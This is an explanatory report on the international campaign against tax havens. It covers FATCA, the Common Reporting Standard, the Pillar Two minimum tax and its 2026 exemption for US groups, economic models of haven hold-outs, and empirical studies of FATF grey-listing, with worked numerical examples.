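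Sullivan used American domestic figures to estimate how much difference reporting by banks and companies was likely to make. Taxpayers declared 96 per cent of income such as dividends and interest, which banks and companies report to the IRS, but only 46 per cent of income with little or no such reporting. Self-employed people earn much of the less-reported income, so the comparison is only suggestive for offshore accounts, but the effect there could be much smaller than 50 points and still be large.

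Most EU member states had already been exchanging data on savings income automatically since July 2005, under an EU directive. Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, Switzerland and several smaller havens instead withheld tax on foreigners' interest, which let their banks keep clients' names secret.

### FATCA's tax on banks

O'Neill had told the Senate that normal exchange of information should not include "fishing expeditions", the critics' term for requests for data on people whom nobody yet suspects. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which required banks all over the world to report data on their American clients.

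Under FATCA a foreign bank has to identify its American account holders and report their accounts every year. If it refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 per cent. A Zurich bank that collected $100 million a year on American bonds and shares, for itself and its clients, would have $30 million of it withheld, even if it had very few American customers. It could avoid the tax by selling its American investments, but few international banks could do without the world's largest capital market.

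Many banks could not comply on their own, because secrecy or data-protection laws at home barred them from handing over client records. Their governments therefore had to change the law or let their banks be taxed. Most governments signed agreements under which banks report to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS. Switzerland at first agreed that its banks would report to the IRS directly. The tax took effect in July 2014, after most large financial centres had reached agreements.

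FATCA also solved the level-playing-field problem. The tax applied to uncooperative banks wherever they were, so a bank in Nassau gained nothing by waiting for banks in Zurich to comply first, and American tax evaders had fewer places to go. The havens' governments also no longer had a common adversary to lobby against, because their own banks wanted a deal. Few other countries could have done the same, because the threat works only if banks need access to the country's market. A 30 per cent tax on payments from Denmark, for example, would have persuaded far fewer banks.

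### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments saw that banks were building systems to find American clients and asked for the same data on their own residents. The OECD's 2014 standard for automatic exchange, the Common Reporting Standard, borrowed much of FATCA's method. It goes by where an account holder is resident for tax, while FATCA also covers American citizens who live abroad. Governments joined through a multilateral agreement, which spared them most of the separate negotiations that Sullivan had counted. The first exchanges took place in September 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

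The standard also deals with simple attempts to hide behind a company. If the surgeon's account belongs to a Jersey company that only holds investments, the bank has to find out who controls the company and report that person. The bank relies on much the same beneficial-owner checks that FATF requires, so if it does them badly, it will report the wrong person or nobody.

The OECD did not copy the 30 per cent tax, so the pressure to join came from peer reviews and the risk of being put on a list, including one the EU now keeps. These had achieved little before 2009, but by 2014 most havens had already changed their laws for FATCA, and extending the same reports to other nationalities cost them less.

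The United States never joined the standard, and it receives far more data under FATCA than it sends. Foreign banks report balances as well as income, and they identify the American owners of companies that only hold investments. In return, the United States sends some partners data, mostly on interest and dividends paid to their residents, without account balances. If a businessman in Mexico City keeps his savings in a Texas bank through a Delaware company, the Mexican tax authority will not learn about the account from FATCA. Some havens get nothing back, though a haven without an income tax has little use for the data.

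By 2018 Switzerland, Luxembourg and six of the seven havens on the 2002 list (all but Liberia) were exchanging account data automatically or had committed to do so. None had to raise its taxes to take part. The Cayman Islands send account data abroad every year and still have no corporate income tax.

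## How the 15 per cent minimum tax works

Exchanging bank data does little to reduce tax avoidance by multinationals, because the profits they shift to havens aren't hidden. The manufacturer that sells a patent to its own island subsidiary lists that subsidiary in its group accounts, where its home tax office can see it. But the tax office often had no right to tax the royalties. The minimum tax gives governments that right. If a large group pays less than 15 per cent tax in any country, other governments can collect most of the difference.

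Countries copy the rules, often called Pillar Two, into their own law from a template, the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021). More than 60 had done so by August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

### Which groups pay, and on what

The tax applies to groups that operate in more than one country and had worldwide revenue of €750 million or more in at least two of the previous four years. A family firm with revenue of €700 million can therefore keep its patent on the island and owe no top-up tax. The rules also exclude government bodies, charities, pension funds, and investment funds that sit at the top of a group. Profits from international shipping are exempt if the company manages its ships from the country where it books the profit. A group can also ignore any country where, on average over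 three years, its revenue is less than €10 million and its profit is less than €1 million.

The group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country by dividing the income taxes of all its companies there by their total profits. VAT, payroll taxes and property taxes don't count. The profit figure comes from the group's financial accounts, with some adjustments. If it came from local tax law, a haven could charge 15 per cent but define profit to exclude nearly everything.

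Using the accounts also prevents most top-up tax charges that would arise only from the timing of tax payments. Suppose a government lets a factory deduct the whole cost of a new machine in the first year. The factory pays little tax that year and more later, and its accounts already record the later tax. The rules generally count that deferred tax, so the delay alone does not trigger a top-up tax.

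The system's central feature is that it calculates a group's tax rate separately for each country. A group that pays 30 per cent on €100 million of profit in Germany and nothing on €100 million of profit on an island has an average rate of 15 per cent. It still owes top-up tax on the island profit, because the German tax counts only for Germany.

Before applying the tax, the group may exclude from its profit in each country an amount equal to 5 per cent of its payroll there plus 5 per cent of the book value of its tangible assets there, such as buildings and machines. The percentages are higher during the first ten years. The European Commission's *Minimum corporate taxation* describes this substance carve-out as a fixed amount of income tied to real activity. A factory with thousands of workers can therefore exclude far more profit than a company that owns only patents, which can exclude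 almost none.

The OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell* sets out the calculation in words, and as a formula it looks like this:

**Top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − 5% of payroll − 5% of tangible assets) − domestic top-up tax**

The last term is any top-up tax that the low-tax country has already collected itself.

### A €100 million profit on a zero-tax island

Suppose a French manufacturer's subsidiary earns €100 million on an island that has no corporate income tax. The subsidiary spends €20 million a year on staff, and its offices and equipment are worth another €20 million. The carve-out is €1 million for payroll and €1 million for assets, which leaves €98 million subject to the top-up tax. The effective rate is zero, so the top-up rate is the full 15 per cent and the tax is €14.7 million.

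If the island does nothing, the French parent pays the €14.7 million to the French treasury under the income inclusion rule, which charges a parent company for its low-taxed subsidiaries. If France had not adopted the rule, the charge would move down the chain of ownership, and a Dutch holding company between the French parent and the island subsidiary would pay the Netherlands instead.

The manufacturer might try to escape by moving its parent company to the island, so that no company in France or the Netherlands owned the subsidiary any longer. The undertaxed profits rule covers this case. It lets countries where the group has other operations share the uncollected top-up tax among themselves. Each country's share depends half on its employees and half on its tangible assets:

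**Share = 50% × (group's staff in the country ÷ its staff in all countries with the rule) + 50% × (the same fraction for tangible assets)**

Suppose the group's factories are in France and Spain, with 80 per cent of the staff and 60 per cent of the assets in France. France gets 70 per cent of the tax, about €10.3 million, and Spain about €4.4 million. France would usually collect its share by refusing the group some of its normal deductions, about €41 million at a French tax rate of 25 per cent.

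The formula excludes countries that haven't adopted the rule. If Spain had adopted it and France had not, Spain would be entitled to the entire €14.7 million, though collecting it might take several years if the Spanish factories made too little taxable profit. One adopting country with a large enough factory can therefore be enough to collect the full tax.

Now suppose the island levies a domestic top-up tax using the same formula. It collects €14.7 million from the subsidiary. The other governments credit that payment in full, so they have nothing left to charge.

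| Where the parent is | Island has no domestic top-up tax | Island has one |
|---|---|---|
| France | France collects €14.7 million | Island collects €14.7 million |
| The island | France collects €10.3 million, Spain €4.4 million | Island collects €14.7 million |

### Why a haven does best to levy the tax itself

The manufacturer pays €14.7 million in all four cases. If the island does not levy the tax, France collects the money instead and the manufacturer saves nothing. The island can therefore levy the tax and keep the revenue without becoming more expensive than a rival that does not levy it.

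A domestic top-up tax lets the island charge the largest groups and keep a zero rate for everyone else. An ordinary corporate tax of 15 per cent would be worse for the island because it would also fall on firms below the €750 million threshold, which owe no top-up tax elsewhere and could leave for another haven.

The manufacturer also has a reason to stay. If it brought the €100 million home, it would pay France 25 per cent, or €25 million. On the island it pays €14.7 million and saves €10.3 million. Before the minimum tax it saved the whole €25 million, so the reward for shifting profit has shrunk by more than half. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave.

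A haven might collect the €14.7 million and give it back as a grant, but the Inclusive Framework can refuse to recognise a tax that comes with such "related benefits". In 2026 it was still writing the guidance on how to identify them. A haven can spend the revenue on better schools, ports or broadband without risking recognition of its tax, even though its multinationals benefit too.

### Why no haven has to agree

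Every earlier tool depended on the haven's cooperation. The 2002 commitments required its promise, and automatic exchange requires its banks to report data and its tax office to pass the data on. The minimum tax needs no such cooperation because France, for example, charges a French company, or refuses deductions to a French factory, under French law. The figures come from the group's own accounts and a standard return that the group files, so the haven's tax office does not have to supply them.

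Havens also have little diplomatic ground for complaint. Under the OECD's "common approach", members of the Inclusive Framework do not have to adopt the rules, but they accept that other members may apply them. A haven in the framework has therefore already accepted that France may tax French parent companies on their profits in the haven.

This design also removes the havens' reason to wait for one another, as they did under the Isle of Man clause. The manufacturer pays the same tax in Jersey as in a haven that refuses to act, so Jersey gains nothing by waiting.

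The argument only works if enough of the countries that host parent companies or factories apply the rules. A group whose parent and subsidiaries were all in countries without the rules would pay no top-up tax on its island profit. Since January 2026, countries with the rules have also made a large exception by no longer applying the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule to groups with an American parent.

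### How the United States got its exemption

The United States already taxed the foreign profits of American companies under rules known as GILTI (global intangible low-taxed income). The 2021 template did not settle how the two systems would coexist. According to CFO Dive, a trade news site, the US Treasury argued that the American rules already dealt effectively with profit shifting and strongly opposed both charges that other countries could levy on American groups.

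Under the income inclusion rule, an American group's Dutch holding company could owe the Netherlands tax on a Bermuda subsidiary. The undertaxed profits rule could also reach profits earned inside the United States. If Congress gave a drug company research credits that cut its American tax rate to 12 per cent, France, where the company has a factory, could claim a share of the missing 3 points. Part of the benefit Congress intended for research would then go to foreign treasuries. A temporary safe harbour had exempted profits in a parent's home country from the undertaxed profits rule if the country's tax rate was high enough, but it expired at the end of 2025.

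On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an order declaring that the deal had no force or effect in the United States (Bruegel's *Has global minimum tax survived Trump* (2026)). Congress then considered a new tax aimed at countries with tax measures it deemed unfair, which included parts of the minimum tax. Like FATCA's 30 per cent charge, the threat relied on foreigners wanting to keep earning money in the American market, but it was aimed at the governments that had led the campaign against havens.

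In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the G7 had reached a "joint understanding" (International Tax Review's *Pillar two taxes won’t apply to US companies*). Lawmakers dropped the retaliatory tax from their bill (RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*). Discussions with Washington that month also covered simpler compliance rules and better treatment of certain tax credits (RegFollower, 2026). The Inclusive Framework approved the full terms on 5 January 2026.

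### What American groups escape

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out the side-by-side arrangement, which lets a group choose to treat its top-up tax as zero under both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule if its ultimate parent is in a country with a qualifying tax system. The exemption covers the group's operations at home and abroad, and its stakes in joint ventures.

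The text doesn't name the United States. A country qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- Its corporate tax rate is at least 20 per cent, and it has a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on a substantial share of large groups' domestic profits.
- It taxes its companies' foreign profits whether or not the foreign subsidiaries pay them out as dividends, with measures against profit shifting.
- There is no material risk that its groups' overall rate will fall below 15 per cent, either at home or on their foreign operations taken together.
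- It gives companies credit for domestic top-up taxes they pay abroad, on the same terms as for other foreign taxes.

On the day of the announcement, the OECD's register listed only the United States (Deloitte, 2026). Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028. The exemption depends on where a group's parent company is based, so a French group with a low-taxed subsidiary in Texas still faces both charges.

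The condition on foreign profits applies to a group's foreign operations taken together. If an American group earns €100 million in Germany, taxed at 30 per cent, and €100 million on the zero-tax island, its average foreign rate is 15 per cent, so it may owe the United States nothing more. A French group with the same profits would owe €14.7 million on its island profits.

### Why domestic top-up taxes still apply

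If the island levies a domestic top-up tax, the American group owes the island €14.7 million, as the French group would. The island must calculate this tax without counting any American tax on the subsidiary's profits. The United States then gives credit for the island's tax. The low-tax country therefore has the first claim, and the parent's country can tax only what is left.

Governments had good reason to keep domestic top-up taxes. These taxes are consistent with the US Treasury's own distinction between American authority over American companies and other countries' authority over business inside their borders. Developing countries also wanted to keep their right to tax profits earned on their territory, and the OECD describes domestic top-up taxes as "a primary mechanism" for protecting that right.

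Ireland's Finance Bill of autumn 2026 keeps American groups under the Irish domestic top-up tax but exempts them from the other top-up taxes from 1 January 2026 (Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026)). Liechtenstein, which has applied the minimum tax since 2024, has drafted changes to add the new safe harbours, including the one for American groups, according to the Government of Liechtenstein. All countries with minimum tax laws have committed to implement the package (EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026)).

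The exemption changes a haven's incentives. The French group pays €14.7 million whatever the island does, but the American group may pay it only if the island charges it. That group has no American tax left to credit the island's charge against, so the charge is an extra cost, which the group could avoid by moving its subsidiary to a haven without a domestic top-up tax. An island that serves mainly American groups may now be better off without such a tax.

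Taxing the French group and sparing the American one would suit the island best, but under the 2026 package a domestic top-up tax keeps its qualified status only if it applies equally to groups that use the American exemption. A haven might also try an ordinary tax that applies only to companies whose parents face the income inclusion rule abroad. Guidance of 11 September 2026 generally stops such taxes from counting towards the 15 per cent, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). France could then charge its own top-up tax, and the French group would pay twice.

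So the haven has to tax all large groups or none. Its choice depends on how many of its customers are American and how easily they could move. The September package also set up peer reviews of national laws, and the Inclusive Framework promised more guidance on discriminatory taxes before the end of 2026.

### Tax breaks for real investment

The January package also changed how the minimum tax treats incentives. Suppose a country taxes a group's €100 million profit at 15 per cent and gives it a €10 million credit for research. The effect of the minimum tax then depends on the form of the credit. The figures below ignore the substance carve-out.

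| Form of the €10 million credit | Tax counted | Profit counted | Top-up tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the tax bill only | €5 million | €100 million | €10 million |
| Refundable, so payable in cash if the tax bill is too small | €15 million | €110 million | €1.5 million |
| Reduces the tax bill only, under the 2026 safe harbour | €15 million | €100 million | None |

Under the original rules, top-up tax cancelled the whole benefit of an ordinary tax credit but only €1.5 million of a refundable one. This gave an advantage to countries that could afford to pay out cash. Ireland, for example, refunds 35 per cent of what companies spend on research.

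The new safe harbour treats certain incentives as though the company had paid the tax. To qualify, an incentive must be open to taxpayers generally, and its size must depend on how much the company spends or how many physical goods it produces. A special low rate on royalties doesn't qualify, because the benefit grows with income, not investment.

The incentives a group can count are also capped, normally at 5.5 per cent of payroll or of yearly depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is greater. A group may instead choose a cap of 1 per cent of the book value of those assets. A group relying on payroll would need to spend about €182 million a year on staff to count the full €10 million in the table. The island subsidiary, with a payroll of €20 million, could count at most €1.1 million.

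The cap makes the safe harbour nearly useless to havens that host patents and little else. It favours places with factories and laboratories, which can still compete by offering tax breaks that bring a group's tax rate below 15 per cent in practice. Speck asks whether the minimum tax will lead to another round of competition through such incentives. The Inclusive Framework has promised to monitor them, because a government could design one that meets the definition but serves mainly to cancel the minimum tax.

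### The dispute over the deal

The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called the agreement "a landmark decision in international tax co-operation". The OECD argues that the package preserves the minimum tax, simplifies it and protects every country's right to tax local profits first. Simplicity also matters to multinationals, which had complained that compliance cost them far more than the tax itself (Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*).

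In the US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, Bessent defended the deal as a victory for American sovereignty over "extraterritorial overreach" and said it protected the value of the American research credit. His principle, that a group's home country should tax its worldwide operations, is a good argument against the undertaxed profits rule, under which France can tax an American company's profits elsewhere because the company has a factory in France. The argument doesn't apply to France's charge on its own parent companies, which rests on the same principle as the American rules.

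Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, concludes that the tax has survived but that the deal gives the United States a competitive advantage. The island example supports the second point. If the haven has no domestic top-up tax, a French group pays €14.7 million, while an American competitor may pay nothing. The French group could get the same treatment only by coming under an American parent company.

The Bloomberg Government opinion article *US' Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026) criticises the deal from the other side, arguing that it constrains future Congresses. The American federal rate is 21 per cent, so Congress could cut it by only one point without failing the 20 per cent test. State taxes don't help, because the test uses the state with the lowest tax and some states have none. Congress can still cut the rate further if it accepts the foreign charges again.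 It has therefore kept its legal sovereignty and given up a little policy autonomy, on much better terms than any haven has obtained.

The OECD has responded to the worry about competition by planning a review, due by 2029, of whether groups are moving their headquarters to escape the tax and whether profits are rising in low-tax places without domestic top-up taxes. The Inclusive Framework has committed to act on any substantial risk. However, it approved the original rules by consensus, and if the review also requires consensus, any remedy that narrowed the American exemption would need American consent.

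## What economic models predict when some havens hold out

Economic models give the OECD good reason to watch low-tax places that have no domestic top-up tax. They predict that when some havens give up a trade, the havens that keep it can earn more. In these models, an economist gives governments, havens and investors simple goals and works out mathematically what they would do. The predictions depend on assumptions that may not fit real havens, and the models differ even on whether large countries would gain from closing havens.

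### Whether havens harm other countries

Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, model havens as draining revenue from other countries, which spend resources trying to limit the loss. In their model, closing some or all of the havens makes the other countries better off. Closing a few of the larger ones benefits everyone, including the remaining havens.

In this model governments can tax wages or capital. Workers evade some of the wage tax, so governments also tax capital. Havens make capital harder to tax, so countries compete by cutting their rates and end up with less money for public services.

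*In praise of tax havens* (Hong and Smart, 2006 working paper; journal version 2010) reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose investors can earn 7 per cent on their money anywhere in the world. If France taxes profits at 30 per cent, a multinational's French factory has to earn 10 per cent before tax to match that. If the multinational finances half the factory with a loan from its own subsidiary in a haven, it can deduct the interest from its French profits, and the factory needs to earn only 8.5 per cent. The firm therefore builds some factories in France that it would otherwise have built elsewhere, and French wages rise.

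France could also respond by raising its tax rate from 30 to about 46 per cent. The factory would again need to earn 10 per cent, so multinationals would invest as much as they did without the haven. French business owners with no haven subsidiary would pay the full 46 per cent. The haven would therefore let France tax them more heavily without driving multinationals away, and the government could give the extra money to workers.

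Hong and Smart find that greater use of havens leads governments to raise their tax rates if those rates start at 50 per cent or less. The country gains overall, though its business owners lose. If tax planning uses real resources, such as lawyers' time, the best policy is to restrict it without banning it.

The economist Niels Johannesen found another possible benefit of havens in a 2010 model. When havens exist, ordinary countries gain less by cutting their own tax rates to attract paper profits (profits that a firm books in a country without doing the work there). They can then all settle on the same high rate and collect more revenue than if some of them had become low-tax countries.

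Hong and Smart's argument depends on governments being unable to tell a multinational from a local firm, and so having to tax both at the same rate. They concede that the benefit shrinks if governments can partly tell them apart. The minimum tax suggests that governments can, since it targets large multinationals and exempts some of the profit they earn from real activity. A government that wants to tax mobile factories lightly can do so directly, without a haven.

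Slemrod and Wilson's model also implies that tax rates should fall as havens grow, while Hong and Smart's implies that they should rise. Hong and Smart cite research that found no fall in effective tax rates on new investment in OECD countries, but they note that governments had cut both headline rates and investment allowances at the same time. The fall in headline rates counts against their prediction, though many things other than havens could have caused it.

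### Why the last haven costs the most

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) concludes that closing havens one at a time costs more than closing them all in a single deal, and may cost so much that the large countries never close them all.

An invented example shows why. Five identical havens share a trade in secret accounts that earns €60 million a year. The clients evade €100 million a year in tax and keep their money offshore as long as any haven is open. The large countries offer each haven a yearly payment to close, which has to match what the haven would earn by staying open.

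| Havens still open | Each earns per year | Yearly payments if one more closes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €12 million | €12 million |
| 4 | €15 million | €27 million |
| 3 | €20 million | €47 million |
| 2 | €30 million | €77 million |
| 1 | €60 million | €137 million |

The large countries would pay €137 million a year to recover €100 million. If they stopped after closing four havens, they would pay €77 million and recover nothing, because all the clients would have moved to the fifth. If they instead made one offer that took effect only when all five havens accepted, each would settle for €12 million, the same amount it would have if it refused. The deal would cost €60 million and leave the large countries €40 million ahead.

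Havens that look ahead could ask for even more. If the first haven expects the other four to sell, it can turn down €12 million and wait to collect the full €60 million.

Threats have the same problem as payments. A sanction that cost each open haven €25 million a year would persuade three of the five to close. The remaining two would then earn €30 million each, more than the sanction cost them, so they would stay open. An AI haven could likewise become more profitable as its rivals closed, if developers moved as easily as deposits do.

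### What happens when havens also compete on fees

In the example, the total trade stays the same size. Elsayyad and Konrad's model has only two havens, but they set their own fees. Some savers never go offshore, and others will use only one haven, perhaps because it is nearby or shares their language. The rest choose the cheaper haven.

Suppose savers in a large country earn €100 million a year on their investments, and the country taxes this at 30 per cent. Savers earning €60 million of that income keep their money at home, two havens each have loyal clients earning €10 million, and savers earning the remaining €20 million use whichever haven charges less. Because the havens undercut each other, each expects to earn only €3 million, the most it could make from its loyal clients alone.

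The government pays one haven €3 million to close. That haven's loyal clients bring their €10 million home and pay €3 million in tax, so the government breaks even. But the other haven, having lost its only competitor, can now charge nearly as much as the tax on €30 million of income, and it earns about €9 million. Savers who used to pay €6 million in fees now pay €12 million in fees and tax, so the country is worse off than before the closure.

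To close the second haven, the government has to pay €9 million, which brings its total payments to €12 million. That equals the extra tax it collects, so it gains nothing, while the savers lose their low fees. A joint offer would cost only €6 million and bring in the same €12 million in tax. The government would gain €6 million and the savers would lose €6 million, which is worthwhile only if public revenue is worth more than private income. Elsayyad and Konrad assume that it is, because other taxes also do economic damage.

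If the large countries can only close havens one at a time, they should start with the one that has the largest base of loyal clients. Suppose one haven's clients have €15 million and the other's have €5 million. Closing both havens costs €12 million if the larger is closed first and about €13.7 million if the smaller is. Elsayyad and Konrad observe that the agreements governments signed around 2009 were mostly with smaller havens.

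Slemrod and Wilson also favour closing large havens first, but in their model non-haven countries gain even from closing only some havens. Elsayyad and Konrad find that partial closure can make those countries worse off, because their savers end up paying higher fees to foreigners. They argue that earlier work, including Slemrod and Wilson's, had overlooked competition between havens. The loss would be small if the remaining havens could not raise their fees much, and whether they could is an empirical question.

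A joint offer can also fail if each haven refuses only because it expects the other to refuse, although a small payment to any haven that accepts alone would solve this. The Isle of Man clause, which tied the havens' promises together in much the same way, is a more worrying precedent. The theory suggests that it was a reasonable request, but it also depended on Switzerland and Luxembourg, and nobody offered them anything to change their minds.

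The model also treats the large countries as a single player. Johannesen (2008), in *Why the fiscal barriers protecting us from tax havens are missing*, explains why these countries may not act as one. A country can tax interest that its firms pay to havens, but a French firm might pay the interest to its own finance company in another EU country, which passes it on to the haven. The French tax then achieves less, so France has less reason to keep it high. Each country therefore sets a lower tax than would be best for all of them together.

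### How a low-tax country can gain from a minimum tax

In practice nobody expects large countries to pay havens to close. Hebous and Keen (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation*, ask whether a minimum tax could benefit both sides without any payment. A change is "Pareto-improving" if at least one side gains and nobody loses.

One argument is that a minimum tax on the low-tax country also leads the high-tax country to raise its rate. Once the low-tax country has to charge more, firms have less reason to shift profits there, so the high-tax country can raise its own rate without losing as much profit to it. That higher rate then pushes some profits back towards the low-tax country.

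The table applies their formulas to an invented case. Companies in a high-tax country earn €300 million, and the low-tax country has hardly any profits of its own. Both governments care only about revenue. Without a minimum tax, the high-tax country settles on a rate of 25 per cent and the low-tax country on 12.5 per cent.

| Minimum rate | High-tax country's rate | Profit shifted | Low-tax country's revenue | High-tax country's revenue |
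|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | €100 million | €12.5 million | €50 million |
| 15% | 26.25% | €90 million | €13.5 million | €55.1 million |
| 15%, no response | 25% | €80 million | €12 million | €55 million |
| 18.75% | 28.1% | €75 million | €14.1 million | €63.3 million |
| 25% | 31.25% | €50 million | €12.5 million | €78.1 million |

The low-tax country does best with a minimum of 18.75 per cent and still breaks even at 25. This is the most favourable case for it. The high-tax government raises its own rate less if it also values the money its companies save by shifting profits. With middling parameter values, Hebous and Keen calculate that a country starting at 12.5 per cent would do best with a minimum of 14.6 per cent and would gain from any minimum below 16.7.

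The low-tax country loses at 15 per cent if the high-tax country does not respond. It breaks even if the high-tax country raises its rate by about 0.4 points, a sixth of the 2.5-point increase imposed on the low-tax country. Hebous and Keen cite estimates that a country cuts its rate by 0.25 to 0.67 points when other countries' average rate falls by one point. If governments respond as strongly to increases, the low-tax country gains. But these estimates come from ordinary tax changes. When German towns came under a minimum business tax, their high-tax neighbours lowered their rates. Hebous and Keen consider the German case a poor guide to how countries would respond, partly because a town's firms often have owners who live elsewhere.

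Their result also depends on both governments setting their rates at the same time. If the high-tax country moves first, a minimum just above the low-tax country's rate can hurt the low-tax country. The high-tax country no longer has to worry about being undercut, so it lowers its own rate to keep more profits at home. The minimum also hurts the low-tax country if that country moves first, because it will already have chosen the rate that suits it best.

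Finally, the model covers only paper profits. That fits an island that hosts patents, but it fits Ireland less well, because Ireland could also lose headquarters and laboratories.

Hebous and Keen describe a 2022 model by Johannesen in which havens that charge no tax are sure to gain from any minimum that leaves some shifted profits in place, because they go from collecting no tax to collecting some. Hebous and Keen reply that many havens already earn fees that grow with the profits booked there. A haven that gains €10 million in tax but loses €12 million in fees would be worse off.

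The minimum tax also greatly reduces the hold-out problem. The last of the five havens could charge so much because it offered a saving that clients could get nowhere else. Under the minimum tax, a lone holdout cannot offer such a saving to a French group, but since the January 2026 exemption it can again offer one to American groups.

### What data can test and where the assumptions fail

In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, when some havens comply, money moves to the others and fees there rise. Researchers can follow the deposits, but fees are harder to observe because banks and lawyers negotiate many of them privately. Evidence that deposits moved would fit the five-haven example, in which the size of the trade never changes, but would not by itself show that fees had risen.

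Hebous and Keen's model predicts that high-tax countries will raise their rates after a minimum tax arrives, and that low-tax countries will collect more revenue as a result. Many low-tax countries began charging top-up taxes only recently, and the American exemption changed the rules soon afterwards, so researchers will find it hard to separate the effects of the taxes from those of the exemption.

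In 2009, the last havens on the OECD's lists agreed within weeks to exchange information, but only on request, and they gave up little of their business. Their quick agreement is therefore weak evidence against the hold-out argument, since we can infer little from it about what it would cost to close them.

Several assumptions make the hold-out problem look worse than it is. Real havens differ, and a depositor who leaves Switzerland may not trust a bank in Nauru. If half the clients in the five-haven example would rather bring their money home than move it to the last haven, that haven's business would be worth €30 million instead of €60 million. A haven that agrees to share information may also do it badly and keep some of its clients, which leaves less business for the holdouts.

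The assumption that havens care only about money is harder to judge. Some gave in early because they feared for their reputations, which would make them cheaper to persuade than the models predict. But a payment to a haven's treasury does not help the bankers and trust lawyers who would lose their jobs, and in a small jurisdiction they may have enough influence to make the government refuse it.

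## Statistical studies of what grey-listing does to money flows

If market enforcement works, banks and investors punish offending countries on their own, and large countries do not have to pay or threaten havens. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that FATF's lists produce this kind of enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works only if investors trust the organisation that judges countries and the countries are competing for foreign money. The prospect of losing that money then gives a listed government a reason to comply.

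According to a Lawfare review of Morse's later book, FATF's lists spare the United States some of the political difficulty of running its own lists or coercing countries directly. The European Commission's failed attempt at a similar list in 2019 suggests that not every organisation has the standing to do this.

*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) mentions that after a listing, depositors may withdraw funds, investors may stay away, extra checks may slow payments, and foreign banks may stop serving local ones. A study that follows only deposits could miss a fall in payments.

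### Selection and anticipation

FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may be leaving anyway. Greece joined the list in February 2010, three months before its first international bailout. Foreign money was leaving Greece that spring mostly because of its debts, so simply comparing inflows before and after the listing would attribute the effects of the debt crisis to FATF. Researchers usually handle this selection problem by controlling for other causes, such as a country's credit rating or American interest rates.

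When banks anticipate a grey-listing, their early reaction tends to hide part of its effect. Suppose the foreign money entering a country each quarter equals 6 per cent of its GDP. FATF publishes a bad evaluation, some banks pull back, and inflows drop to 5 per cent before the listing and 4.5 per cent after it. Comparing the quarters just before and after the listing shows a drop of 0.5 percentage points, although inflows fell by 1.5 points over the whole process.

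### Mixed results from the early studies

Kudrle (2009) examined 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, according to Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). He calculated each haven's share of the offshore banking business recorded by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and found that listing had little systematic effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance add that some havens' bank balances fell after a listing while others' rose.

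A haven's share is an imperfect measure, however. FATF listed a group of havens together in June 2000. If all of them had lost a tenth of their business, their shares would have fallen by less than a tenth, because the total would have shrunk too. Kudrle's results are also only indirect evidence about today's grey list, because he studied FATF's older list of non-cooperative countries, which FATF had emptied by 2006, and the OECD's tax-haven list.

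Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro followed 126 countries, 29 of them listed by FATF, from 2000 to 2015. They found no consistent effect on total foreign bank claims. When they separated the two directions, outflows rose but inflows did not fall. Their data were annual, so they could have missed a sharp drop in a single quarter.

Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) used monthly data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. They found that between 2004 and 2014, the number of payments a country received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10 per cent after FATF grey-listed it. They found no consistent change in the payments the country sent abroad, and no fall in payments between two grey-listed countries. This pattern fits market enforcement well, because under that theory the hesitation comes from banks in countries that are not on the list.

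The 7 per cent fall is in the number of payments received, not their total value. A $200 transfer from a nurse in London to her mother in Accra counts as much as a $20 million payment for cocoa. Banks earn little on small transfers and have the most reason to drop them when checks become more expensive, so the amount of money received may have fallen by less than 7 per cent.

### Ten listed countries or forty-seven

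Morse used BIS data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt securities, and found that listing reduced them by about 15 per cent. She had collected listing dates for 47 countries, but only 10 of them contributed to this estimate.

The other 37 dropped out because of missing statistics. Her model controlled for seven other influences, including inflation, economic growth and the money supply, and excluded a country's data for any quarter in which one of these was missing. This reduced the data from 3,288 observations to 656. Some countries were left only with quarters when they were on the list, so there was no earlier period to compare them with.

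Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated her analysis and got the same result. They then removed the controls, first with the 10 listed countries and then with all 47.

| Listed countries in the sample | Controls | Estimated fall in bank liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 15% |
| 10 | No | 14% |
| 47 | No | 3%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Removing the controls barely changed the 10-country result. The effect shrank because countries were added, which suggests that the original 10 were unusual. The missing quarters were not random either, since the model had lost more of the listed countries' quarters when their bank liabilities were large.

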